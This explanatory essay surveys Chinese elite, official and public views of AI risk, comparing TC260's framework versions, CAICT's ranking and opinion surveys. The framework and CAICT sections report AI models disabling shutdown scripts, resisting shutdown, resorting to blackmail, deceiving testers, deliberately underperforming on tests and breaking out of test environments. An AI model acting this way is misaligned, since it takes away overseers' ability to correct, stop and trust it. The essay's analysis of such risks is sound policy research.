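# How the Chinese public and Chinese elites see AI risk: present applications and future advanced AI

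## What do people in China mean by present application risks and future AI risks?

People who discuss AI risk in China usually separate two concerns. The first is harm from the AI that banks, hospitals and city governments already use. The second is what far more capable systems might do later, including escaping human control. China and the United States build the world's most advanced AI systems, and Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says China has the most extensive and detailed AI regulations of any country. How people in China weigh the two concerns therefore matters well outside the country.

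Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has given perhaps the plainest statement of the split between present application risks and future AI risks. She was asked about Chinese views of AI risk on a panel at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit on 10 February 2025. She answered that "most people look at the safety issue on two levels", according to her centre's English record, *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

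One level is application. Fu said AI was spreading fast through the economy, finance, urban management, healthcare and scientific research, and the resulting problems had created urgent demand for regulation and technical fixes. The other level, in the English record, is "the risks accompanied by AI technology development". The Chinese version, Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), more clearly describes risks in the development of the technology (技术发展中的风险), which Fu connects to "future risks" and to the theory of artificial general intelligence (AGI). An op-ed under her name later that month, Fu (2025), *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, has "generative AI" where both records have AGI. The difference matters because generative AI is already in use in chatbots, and the term in the Chinese text, 通用人工智能 (general AI), leaves no doubt that she meant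 AGI.

Application risk is harm from AI as people use it today, through error, misuse or abuse in a particular setting. Future risk is the harm people expect from systems much more capable than today's.

Fu lists laws, official guidance and new companies that sell safety technology as examples of what China has done about application risks. For future development, she lists diplomacy: a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration (a 2023 statement by governments on risks from the most advanced AI), and a 2024 United Nations resolution. The resolution is an odd fit because it is about helping countries build AI capacity, not restraining dangerous systems. Fu adds geopolitical interference as a third level of concern. She warned that if China and the US cannot work together, the machine will probably win, according to Zhao's newspaper report of the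 same panel, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*.

"Most people" is the impression of a well-placed former diplomat speaking to foreigners, not a survey finding, and she had an interest in the subject. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names her among the policy figures whom China's new AI safety network raised to prominence, and that network launched on the margins of the same summit. Her account helps show how informed people in China divide the subject, but not how many people worry about either part.

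### A lending model and a system nobody can stop

Suppose a bank lets a model decide who gets a loan, and the model turns down people who would have repaid. The harm is happening now, to specific people. Detecting it takes some work because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor can compare refusal rates between groups with similar incomes and credit records, or persuade the bank to lend to a random sample of those the model refused and track whether they repay. The bank, the firm that built the model and perhaps the financial regulator can then be held to account. The bank also has familiar remedies. It can review the refusals by hand, retrain the model or switch it off.

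One future risk is an AI system that its operators cannot switch off. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor and an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, described one way this could happen in a July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which Pekingnology (2026) published in English. In this scenario, AI enters a cycle of continuous self-improvement without human engineers, and from then on nobody can know how capable it will become. No such system exists, so researchers cannot count its victims and have to rely on arguments about how it would behave and on tests of current models.

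*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) points to 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, which Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 after controlled hacking tests. The tests caused no known harm. They make it hard to dismiss worry about control as pure speculation, though an agent that oversteps its permissions in a test is far from a system that nobody can stop. The main dispute among scientists, in China and elsewhere, is how far such test results predict a real loss of control. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS contrasts climate change, which has measurable indicators and a growing consensus, with AI, where nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination or superintelligent takeover is the greatest danger.

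Responsibility for future risks is also harder to assign. The developer is the obvious candidate, but the people at risk may live in countries with no say over that developer. This is presumably why Chinese experts who discuss future risk turn so quickly to cooperation between governments, which fixing a lending model doesn't require. Fu recalls telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with everyone else. Xue took a similar message to a meeting on existential risk in Washington in April 2026. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) reports that speakers there called for stronger international cooperation.

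Present and future risks differ most in their remedies. China has working measures for AI in present use, and Sheehan lists mandatory registration and testing of models, technical standards, labels on AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots. For more powerful systems, he reports that even the leading scientists in Silicon Valley and Shanghai do not know how to keep the technology safe. The present measures do not simply carry over, because people cannot correct a system once they have lost the ability to do so. The safeguard has to work beforehand, without a record of past failures to learn from, whereas a bank can correct its model after the first hundred bad refusals.

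Other Chinese experts divide AI risks differently from Fu. Xue sorts them into malicious use or misuse, loss of control (which he finds the most concerning) and systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society. He thinks misuse and loss of control have already begun to emerge, while systemic effects are only starting because society has not yet adopted AI on a large scale. This nearly reverses the usual timetable, since the broad effects of ordinary applications come last. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, sorts risks by level. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, he puts loss of control at the "technical level" together with hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that chatbots produce every day. His "application level" includes deepfakes, but also AI that helps terrorists or adds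 to biological dangers. The phrase "application-level risk" in a Chinese text therefore does not necessarily mean a small risk. Official frameworks have their own categories.

### AGI, frontier models, loss of control, existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, writing in the same CISS volume, contrasts it with narrow AI built for a single task, and notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept. In Lu's account, China is approaching general capability by spreading AI through industry and government instead of relying entirely on the most advanced models. If a Chinese plan doesn't mention AGI, that is therefore weak evidence about whether its drafters take the idea seriously. Lu's account may also help explain why application comes first in Fu's, since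 the national effort goes into application.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change as the technology advances. Singer and colleagues explain that people often say "frontier AI risks" when they mean catastrophic ones, such as AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, because they associate these with the most advanced systems. Frontier risks include both present and future risks, because a model on sale today might help someone build a weapon, while full loss of control is still a future risk.

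Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), is used more broadly. Li Qiang, a law professor who wrote the entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. He proposed that loss of control means either that the system fails to operate in accordance with the objectives people intended or that people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Read literally, the first condition would cover the lending model. Li also includes the danger that extremists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which is a loss of control over knowledge rather than over a machine. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), a companion list written by American participants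 in the same unofficial US-China dialogue, defines the term more narrowly as humans being unable to direct or oversee the system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. A Chinese official who warns of *shikong* may therefore mean that people cannot control an AI system, that it fails to do what they intended, or that it spreads dangerous knowledge.

Existential risk usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The American glossary sets an unusually low and precise bar, counting any event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or make half of global infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. It uses "catastrophic risk" for events that meet the same thresholds within one nation.

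### One word for safety and security

English speakers tend to use "safety" for faulty machinery and "security" for attackers, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains. Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both. In politics, *guojia anquan* means both national security and state security, and Decoding China's *Security*, a guide to the Party's vocabulary, defines it as consolidating the Communist Party's rule and protecting it from threats at home and abroad. "AI *anquan*" can therefore refer to a system that will not shut down, hackers who steal a model, or a chatbot that gives an answer about Taiwan that the Party considers wrong. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) writes "safety/security" where the context does not show which is meant.

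Readers can mistake present risks for future ones, or the reverse. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) mentions Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk near the start, although its title could suggest a paper about hacking.

The opposite mistake is probably more common now. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a strong similarity between the pledge and Western thinking about catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that reading by pointing to a Chinese standard on generative AI, also in the name of *anquan*, which ten of the signatories had helped to draft. The standard requires developers to guard against 31 risks, and lists violations of "core socialist values" first. Sample test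 questions sold as a supplement to it treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. The overlap in drafters is good evidence that the companies know the political sense of *anquan*, but they may also have meant something else by it in the pledge. What they test for would help show whether they did.

Context sometimes settles what *anquan* means. When Party leaders called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, they placed the phrase in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan infers that they meant large-scale threats to the public, though he does not identify exactly which ones. He also finds that the older slogan that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" is easy to misread. Its context suggested national security and China's sovereign control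 over the technology, though it sounds like a promise to keep machines under human control.

### The public, the elite and the institutions

The public means ordinary adults, who encounter AI as users, patients, borrowers or employees and whose opinions reach outsiders mostly through surveys. The elite is a looser group of students at top universities, leading scientists, company heads and officials. Students are included because they may become influential. Graduates of the selective computer science class that Andrew Yao founded at Tsinghua have started leading AI companies. Scientists have more political weight than their American counterparts, according to Sheehan, because they fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to steer public debate than American technology executives. Scientists' concerns may therefore be a better guide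 to future policy than those of chief executives.

Elite views may have shaped some of the public opinion that surveys measure. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws largely on speeches that scientists gave in Chinese to Chinese audiences, and argues that the views in them are among the most authoritative an interested layperson will have heard.

A handful of official and semi-official bodies come up repeatedly:

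- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and AI, and companies must file their models with it before a public launch.
- TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding official guide to AI risks.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, or industry ministry, promotes and oversees the technology industry.
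- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests AI models.
- The Ministry of State Security is the main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, and the "security" in its name is *anquan*.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the network Fu was describing in Paris, a coalition of existing institutions that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes and, as of mid-2025, did not test models itself.

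## How do official documents classify and rank the two kinds of risk?

The AI Safety Governance Framework, the most detailed of China's official documents on AI risk, sorts risks by where they come from: flaws in the technology, the way people use it, or its wider effects on society. China's official documents do not separate present risks from future ones the way Fu Ying did in Paris. The standards committee TC260 has published a new version of the Framework every September since 2024. Loss of control was one item near the end of the risk list in version 1.0, but by version 3.0 it appears in some form in all three categories.

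The Framework also explains how to grade a risk, but it doesn't rank risks such as runaway AI and leaked data against each other. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, published such a ranking in November 2025. It gave loss of control over AGI a medium-low priority because this seemed unlikely to happen soon. That reasoning works only if people could prepare quickly once the danger looked closer.

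### A guide without legal force

The Framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare version 2.0 with the US standards agency's voluntary framework for AI risk, but expect China to turn its own into binding standards much faster. A risk's inclusion in the Framework is therefore only a weak sign of future rules, because version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks and does not make clear which of them the Communist Party cares about most.

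The CAC, China's main AI regulator, guides the drafting of the framework, but the drafting bodies vary by version. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among its acknowledged contributors. For 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre as drafting bodies.

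The Framework is better evidence of what Chinese policy experts think if its drafters are writing mainly for a Chinese audience rather than for foreign diplomats. TC260 issues an official English translation, which suggests a diplomatic purpose. But it releases the Framework at a domestic cybersecurity week, and in 2025 China took a different AI initiative to the United Nations the week after that release. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main readers are Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers.

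### Two categories in 2024, three since 2025

The official English text of version 1.0, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), has two categories of risk, inherent and application. Wen's account agrees, as does SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says 1.0 also had a third category, derivative risks, which included job losses, electricity use and students losing their creativity. These closely match what others report from 2.0, so Geopolitechs probably attributed the newer category to 1.0 by mistake.

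Inherent risks come from flaws in the models, data, algorithms or computing equipment. The 1.0 list includes opaque reasoning, bias, hallucinations, poisoned training data and the danger that foreign governments will cut off China's supply of chips. Application risks come from misuse, abuse and malicious use. In 1.0, TC260 divided them into risks in cyberspace, in the real world, to people's thinking and to ethics. The real-world group includes both mistakes by self-driving cars and diagnostic software and AI that helps non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

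Version 2.0 added derivative risks, meaning the wider effects of AI on society, the environment and human control. It also added five grades of risk and organised its safety advice around the stages of an AI system's life. Version 1.0 had referred vaguely to "traditional views on employment", while 2.0 predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labour.

The passage on weapons also grew in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer call it perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations, citing AI-made weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples. His claim seems overstated, because both dangers already appear in 1.0. So does one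 remedy that Sheehan and Singer quote from 2.0, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training. Version 2.0 added detail and some further remedies, and made the dangers more prominent.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three categories and ties each to a description of AI. AI is an information technology, so it inevitably has defects (inherent risk). It is a tool for raising productivity, so people can misuse it (application risk). It is also a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, so it affects society, the environment, culture and ethics, and may escape human control (derivative risk).

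Most of the new material in 3.0 concerns agents. The drafters say this is because AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. They list agents first among the application risks, followed by robots and other AI with a physical body, and added an appendix on managing agents. In the Chinese text, that appendix takes up nine pages, while the whole list of derivative risks takes about two. Page counts are a crude measure, but these suggest that the drafters expect most of the work to be in managing agents.

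Even in China, not everyone uses the three categories. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2026), a paper in a Chinese engineering journal, still sorts the risks of language models into inherent and application risks, then grades each as high, medium or low.

### Where loss of control went

In version 1.0, loss of control is the last item under ethics, the last group of application risks. It is titled "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" and is the only risk on the list with "future" in its title. The entry describes the possibility that AI will acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

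China's AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 offers little against the risk of losing control of AI. Its technical remedies for ethical risks are to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip AI in key sectors with emergency controls. These controls might stop a faulty system in a power station, but they would do little about a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

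Version 2.0 has a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, with loss of control at the top. Sheehan and Singer quote its requirement that humans "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and its suggestion of circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. Loss of control probably also moved into the new derivative category in version 2.0. Geopolitechs includes self-aware AI beyond human control in its list of derivative risks, though it mistakenly attributes that list to version 1.0.

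Version 3.0 clearly classes escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it lists related behaviours as inherent flaws of models. It warns that, to finish a task, a model may break rules, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it. Some broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

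Both lists include acquiring outside resources without permission, which TC260 treated in 2024 as part of a speculative future and in 2026 as a defect of current models. This is the clearest sign in the three texts that officials have changed their minds about when the problem begins. The reclassification may also change who has to deal with the problem, because each category in the Framework has its own countermeasures, and a model defect is more obviously the developer's responsibility than a general danger to humanity.

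The two placements of loss of control roughly follow the two meanings of the term in the Tsinghua CISS glossary. In the first sense, a model no longer does what people intended, as when it disables its shutdown script, even if an engineer then shuts it down. In the second sense, nobody can shut it down, and TC260 classes that as a derivative risk.

Some of the application risks in 3.0 also involve control. In one, an agent with a legitimate task attacks a computer system without being told to, because the attack would help it complete the task. In another, one robot in a fleet goes out of control and sets off a chain of accidents.

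Preventing loss of control is one of the five governance principles in version 3.0. None of the four principles in version 1.0 covered it. The safety principle in version 1.0 promised timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and version 3.0 adds threats to human survival and development.

### Why the categories do not match present and future

The "application" and "derivative" categories do not correspond neatly to present and future risks, even though Fu's first level is called application and escape from human control is classed as a derivative risk. Derivative risks also include pressure on jobs and electricity supplies, and data centres already use a lot of electricity. Application risks include attacks that agents start on their own initiative, which seemed far-fetched until recently. Inherent risks include hallucinations, which are already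 common, and models deceiving their testers, which worries people mainly because of what a stronger model might do through deception.

The Framework's categories group risks by where they start, which helps a regulator or developer see where to look for a remedy. They are not based on when a risk might occur. A risk can become more urgent without changing category, or change category because the drafters have learned more about its cause. The number of derivative risks in the Framework is therefore a poor measure of official concern about the future.

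The preface to 3.0 is better evidence because it discusses time directly. It states that AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own development, with models that learn and optimise by themselves and improve themselves recursively. This is the scenario that worries Xue Lan, the State Council adviser. The preface also calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. This is strikingly direct for an official Chinese text, though it doesn't commit anyone to action.

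A page later, the section on principles makes AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal of governance, and calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic AI risks. Both priorities were already in 1.0, so development still ranks first despite the warning about self-improving AI. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice, and the principles of 3.0 are consistent with that judgment.

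The drafters' comments at the launch were more practical than the preface. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre named two gaps: regular professional testing for problems such as polluted training data and back doors in open-source components, and coordination where AI overlaps with data security and privacy. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. These measures would help with a faulty product on the market, but it is unclear how much they would help with self-improving AI, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested.

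### Grading a hospital assistant

The Framework sorts risks by origin and, since version 2.0, has also included a method for grading their severity. The grade is based on the application setting (what the AI does, and what depends on it), the AI's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The five grades in 2.0 are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. CNR reports that 3.0 places more emphasis than earlier versions on grading and on matching safety measures to the grade.

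To see how the two steps fit together, suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads medical records, talks to patients about their symptoms and can issue prescriptions. The table sorts some possible failures by the definitions in 3.0. Neither the example nor the sorting comes from TC260.

| Possible failure | Category | Could it happen now? |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents a dose | Inherent | Yes |
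| The model disables the script that should shut it down | Inherent | Yes, similar cases have occurred |
| The hospital gives the assistant too many permissions, and it changes records it should only read | Application | Yes |
| A drug dealer uses the assistant to obtain opioids | Application | Yes |
| Doctors stop checking doses and lose the skill | Derivative | Yes, gradually |
| A far more capable successor evades every attempt to stop it | Derivative | No |

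Only the last row of the table is fully a future risk, and it shares a category with doctors getting out of practice. The drug dealer's case is also harder to classify than the table suggests. If he hides instructions in a message to the assistant, 3.0 classifies the weakness he exploits as an inherent risk (an injection attack), but the hijacking of the agent's goal and his malicious use of the system as application risks. To prevent a repeat, a hospital would need to look at all three.

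A medical AI assistant in a pilot at one clinic might suggest skin creams, with a doctor signing every prescription. A risk grade of "low" or "moderate" seems fair, because the setting is fairly safe, the AI decides little by itself and few patients are involved. If 500 hospitals let the same model prescribe any drug without a signature, all three factors would get worse, and "major" would be easier to defend. The possible failures are much the same in both cases, but in the second they could do more harm before somebody noticed.

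These grades are guesses, and two health officials could reasonably disagree. Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in 2.0 "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and its drafters ask each sector's regulators to adapt it. A health regulator would have to decide how much a doctor's signature lowers the grade, or whether a huge number of users raises the grade of a harmless task.

The method works less well for future risks. If a developer is testing a very advanced model that nobody outside the company uses yet, the model has almost no application setting or scale, so only its level of intelligence would raise its grade. Yet some of the incidents in 3.0 happened during testing, when models broke out of their test environments. The grade depends on "dimensions such as" these three, which leaves room for other factors.

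In Version 1.0, TC260 proposed that the authorities register AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, as well as those in specific industries. That threshold would have covered a powerful model whether or not anyone was using it. A separate September 2025 guideline on responding to AI incidents has four grades of severity and does not explicitly address frontier risks, as the newsletter AI Safety in China notes.

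### CAICT's ranking

CAICT went further than TC260 and compared different risks with one another. AI Safety in China, which the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI publishes, summarised its report of 24 November 2025. CAICT proposed to set priorities by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology:

- High priority goes to risks with severe consequences and high likelihood that current systems already show. CAICT gave no specific examples.
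- Medium priority goes to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are likely but not very severe. The technology is mature.
- Medium-low priority goes to self-awareness and loss of control in AGI. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term, and the technology is immature.
- Low priority could go to uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, or to risks of limited scope that have not reached the physical world.

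CAICT's report ranked data leaks from chatbots above the loss of control over AGI. It still called for long-term monitoring of the AGI risk and technical preparation as capabilities grow. Its section on "frontier risks" covered resistance to alignment (presumably models that resist attempts to make them behave as intended) and self-awareness. The evidence for self-awareness included a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, since machines can exchange compressed signals without being aware of anything. The report did not cover nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, although CAICT's president had stressed those risks in public.

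There are sensible arguments for this ranking. Data leaks already harm people, and regulators have limited staff. Rules written for a system that nobody has built may not suit the one that eventually gets built. CAICT was also ranking governance measures, and a person can think loss of control deserves a lot of research without wanting officials to regulate it yet.

Still, the method is biased against future risks. It marks AGI down once because its dangers are unlikely soon and again because the technology is immature, though the immaturity is much of the reason the dangers are unlikely soon. It also seems to give severity too little weight. If each data leak did one unit of harm and there were 100 a year, the expected harm would be 100 units a year. If a loss of control would do a million units of harm and had a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given year, its expected harm would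 be 1,000 units a year. These numbers are invented, and with a chance of one in a hundred thousand, the leaks would have the higher expected harm. The ranking depends on which probability is right, but words like "high" and "low" don't distinguish between them.

The larger problem is that preparation may take longer than the warning allows. A hospital can fix a data leak within days or weeks of finding it, so little is lost by waiting for the first report. But suppose engineers need six years to develop and test a dependable way of stopping an advanced agent, and clear signs of danger appear two years before the danger arrives. If they wait for those signs, they will finish four years late, however unlikely the danger looked at the start. Low present likelihood justifies delay only if preparation takes less time than the warning gives. It could also justify doing nothing if preparation cost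 more than the harm it was likely to prevent, but that is hard to argue about a harm that CAICT itself rates as very severe.

CAICT's defenders could reply that monitoring and technical preparation are exactly what it recommended. Much then depends on whether anyone is doing them.

### What CAICT tests, and what it has published since

The November report compares Chinese and foreign safety evaluations. CAICT found that the methods overlap, but that foreign evaluators focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. A benchmark that CAICT helps run with an industry alliance is consistent with the Chinese focus, as it covers content security, data security and ethics.

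Cyberattacks are an exception. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Nine of the models were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI (2026), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese. Non-experts who asked for attack code got something that worked in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused more advanced prompt attacks less than 40% of the time. Help with hacking is a frontier risk by most definitions, so Chinese evaluators do test for some frontier risks, apparently those that have already appeared.

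This makes the ranking circular. If evaluators rarely test for deception or resistance to shutdown, they will rarely find either, and both will continue to seem unlikely.

CAICT's later *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a research report on AI safety governance dated 2025 but published in January 2026, offers no new ranking in its chapters on the state of AI governance and the main risks. Its opening fits the earlier ranking, stating that attention around the world has shifted from large-scale risks to concrete problems that hold industry back.

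Some of the evidence CAICT cites is hard to reconcile with a medium-low priority. It describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 out of 100 runs, and an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it faced shutdown. It also cites research suggesting that models behave more safely when they notice they are being tested. CAICT classified all this under inherent risks, eight months before TC260 did the same in version 3.0. These staged tests of current models do not show that a loss of control over AGI is close, but they make it harder to say with confidence that it is "unlikely in the near term".

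The January report also gives reasons to doubt the ranking's method. CAICT concedes that the probability of some harms, including job losses and the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons, is difficult to calculate. It also argues that developers can't rely on fixing problems such as failed alignment or loss of control after they occur, because the models' limits are unclear and keep changing. If that is right, the case for preparing early is stronger than a medium-low priority suggests.

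The report's passage on testing models for deceptive behaviour describes methods from Anthropic, Apollo Research, OpenAI and their partners, all of them foreign. From CAICT's 2026 evaluations, Ding's ChinAI newsletter highlights tests of coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones, security agents and how much coding AI can do by itself. The last of these could give some indication of progress towards self-improving AI. None of the tests Ding mentions checks whether a model will let people switch it off, though his list is only a selection.

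## How worried is the Chinese public about AI, and about which risks?

Most people in China tell pollsters that AI does more good than harm, and most also say they worry about it. Their best-documented worries are about risks from present applications, such as wrong answers, faked content, fraud and lost jobs. Pollsters seldom ask about future risks, but when researchers did in early 2026, Chinese respondents agreed more strongly that unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence than that AI would cause widespread unemployment.

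### The gap with the United States

Most of the figures that journalists quote come from two surveys. One is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), for which researchers questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In China, 69% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang quotes both figures in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate* (2026), as does Vivian Wang in a *New York Times* article excerpted in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026).

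The other figure comes from a survey by the polling company Ipsos, included in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics. More than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with less than 45% of Americans, as Zilan Qian reports in an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

The two Chinese figures differ by at least 16 points, probably in part because of the wording. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a single favourable statement, and some people agree with most statements in a poll. In the Melbourne survey, only 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so about a fifth took neither side. The survey's 69% is therefore probably the better estimate of how many people have a clearly favourable view. The gap with the United States is very large on either measure.

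Neither question measures worry, though. In the same Melbourne survey, 67% of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, and 51% had experienced or seen some. Only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so at least 57% were concerned about AI but did not hold that view.

Chinese views of regulation are similarly mixed. University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers found that 63% thought AI needed regulation, while 69% thought current safeguards were sufficient. Many people seem to want rules and to believe that China already has them. But only 49% knew of any AI regulations or policies in their country, so at least a fifth of respondents thought the safeguards were sufficient without knowing of any rules, presumably because they trust the government in general.

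### How trust and worry can rise together

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), a study of Chinese adults, tests the common theory that trust makes people accept a new technology product by making its risks look smaller. It finds this true for only one kind of trust. The researchers propose the term "vigilant trust" for openness to AI combined with continued attention to what could go wrong.

The data come from a national survey by the Institute of Sociology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. Interviewers visited homes in 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025 and collected 10,294 valid responses from people aged 18 to 70. Respondents rated every statement from 1 to 7.

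The researchers measured four parts of trust with a short set of statements about automated technology in general. One part, a "trusting stance", is a readiness to rely on automated systems before knowing much about a particular one. The other three are beliefs that such systems are competent, that they are benevolent (they act in the user's interest), and that they have integrity (they keep to principles such as honesty and fairness).

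The researchers measured perceived benefits with six statements about convenience, efficiency and cost, and perceived risks with eight statements on subjects such as job losses, privacy, biased algorithms and ethics. To measure acceptance, they asked about eleven uses of AI, including chatbots, medical robots and self-driving cars. The averages were 4.97 for benefits, 4.50 for risks and 4.58 for acceptance, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. On average, then, respondents leaned towards agreeing that AI brings both benefits and risks.

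Belief in benevolence was associated with lower perceived risk (a coefficient of −0.20). A trusting stance was associated with slightly higher perceived risk (0.07) and with higher perceived benefits. Belief in competence and integrity was associated with higher perceived benefits but had no clear association with perceived risk. These results control for the other kinds of trust and for how much people knew about AI. People who saw more risk were also slightly more willing to accept AI, but this correlation (0.11) was much weaker than the one between perceived benefits and acceptance (0.49).

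Suppose, for example, that a woman is willing to try an AI service that assesses medical symptoms. Over a month, she gets some quick and useful answers and catches one bad mistake. Her neighbour distrusts the idea and never looks at the service, so the woman now knows of more benefits and more risks than her neighbour does. If she also believed that the service was meant to serve her interests, she would have less reason to suspect it of selling her data or steering her towards expensive drugs, so perceived benevolence might lower perceived risk. Perceived competence could raise or lower perceived risk, because a very capable system can also do more damage. In one of the study's additional analyses, people who thought automated systems were more competent saw more risk.

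The researchers suggest three reasons why people who see more risk in AI are no less accepting of it. These people may have thought harder about AI. They may see the risks clearly but judge the benefits to be larger. Or they may regard risk as a normal part of progress in a country that introduces new technology quickly. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

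Some people may also tend to agree with most statements, which would make their scores for trust, benefits, risks and acceptance rise together. The researchers checked whether a single factor dominated the answers, and the largest accounted for only 21.5% of the variation. The negative result for benevolence doesn't fit this explanation either. But this tendency could easily produce a link as weak as 0.07.

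The researchers dropped an item that measured wariness of automated systems. They had planned to reverse it and combine it with the statement about competence, but the two barely correlated (0.13), so people who called the systems competent were hardly less wary of them. This could be a clear case of vigilant trust, or it could be people simply agreeing with both statements.

The study gives good evidence that worry does not stop Chinese people from accepting AI, but weaker evidence that trust makes them more watchful. Worry and acceptance seem to coexist outside China too. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that those who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The link was fairly similar across countries.

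### Worries about AI as it is now

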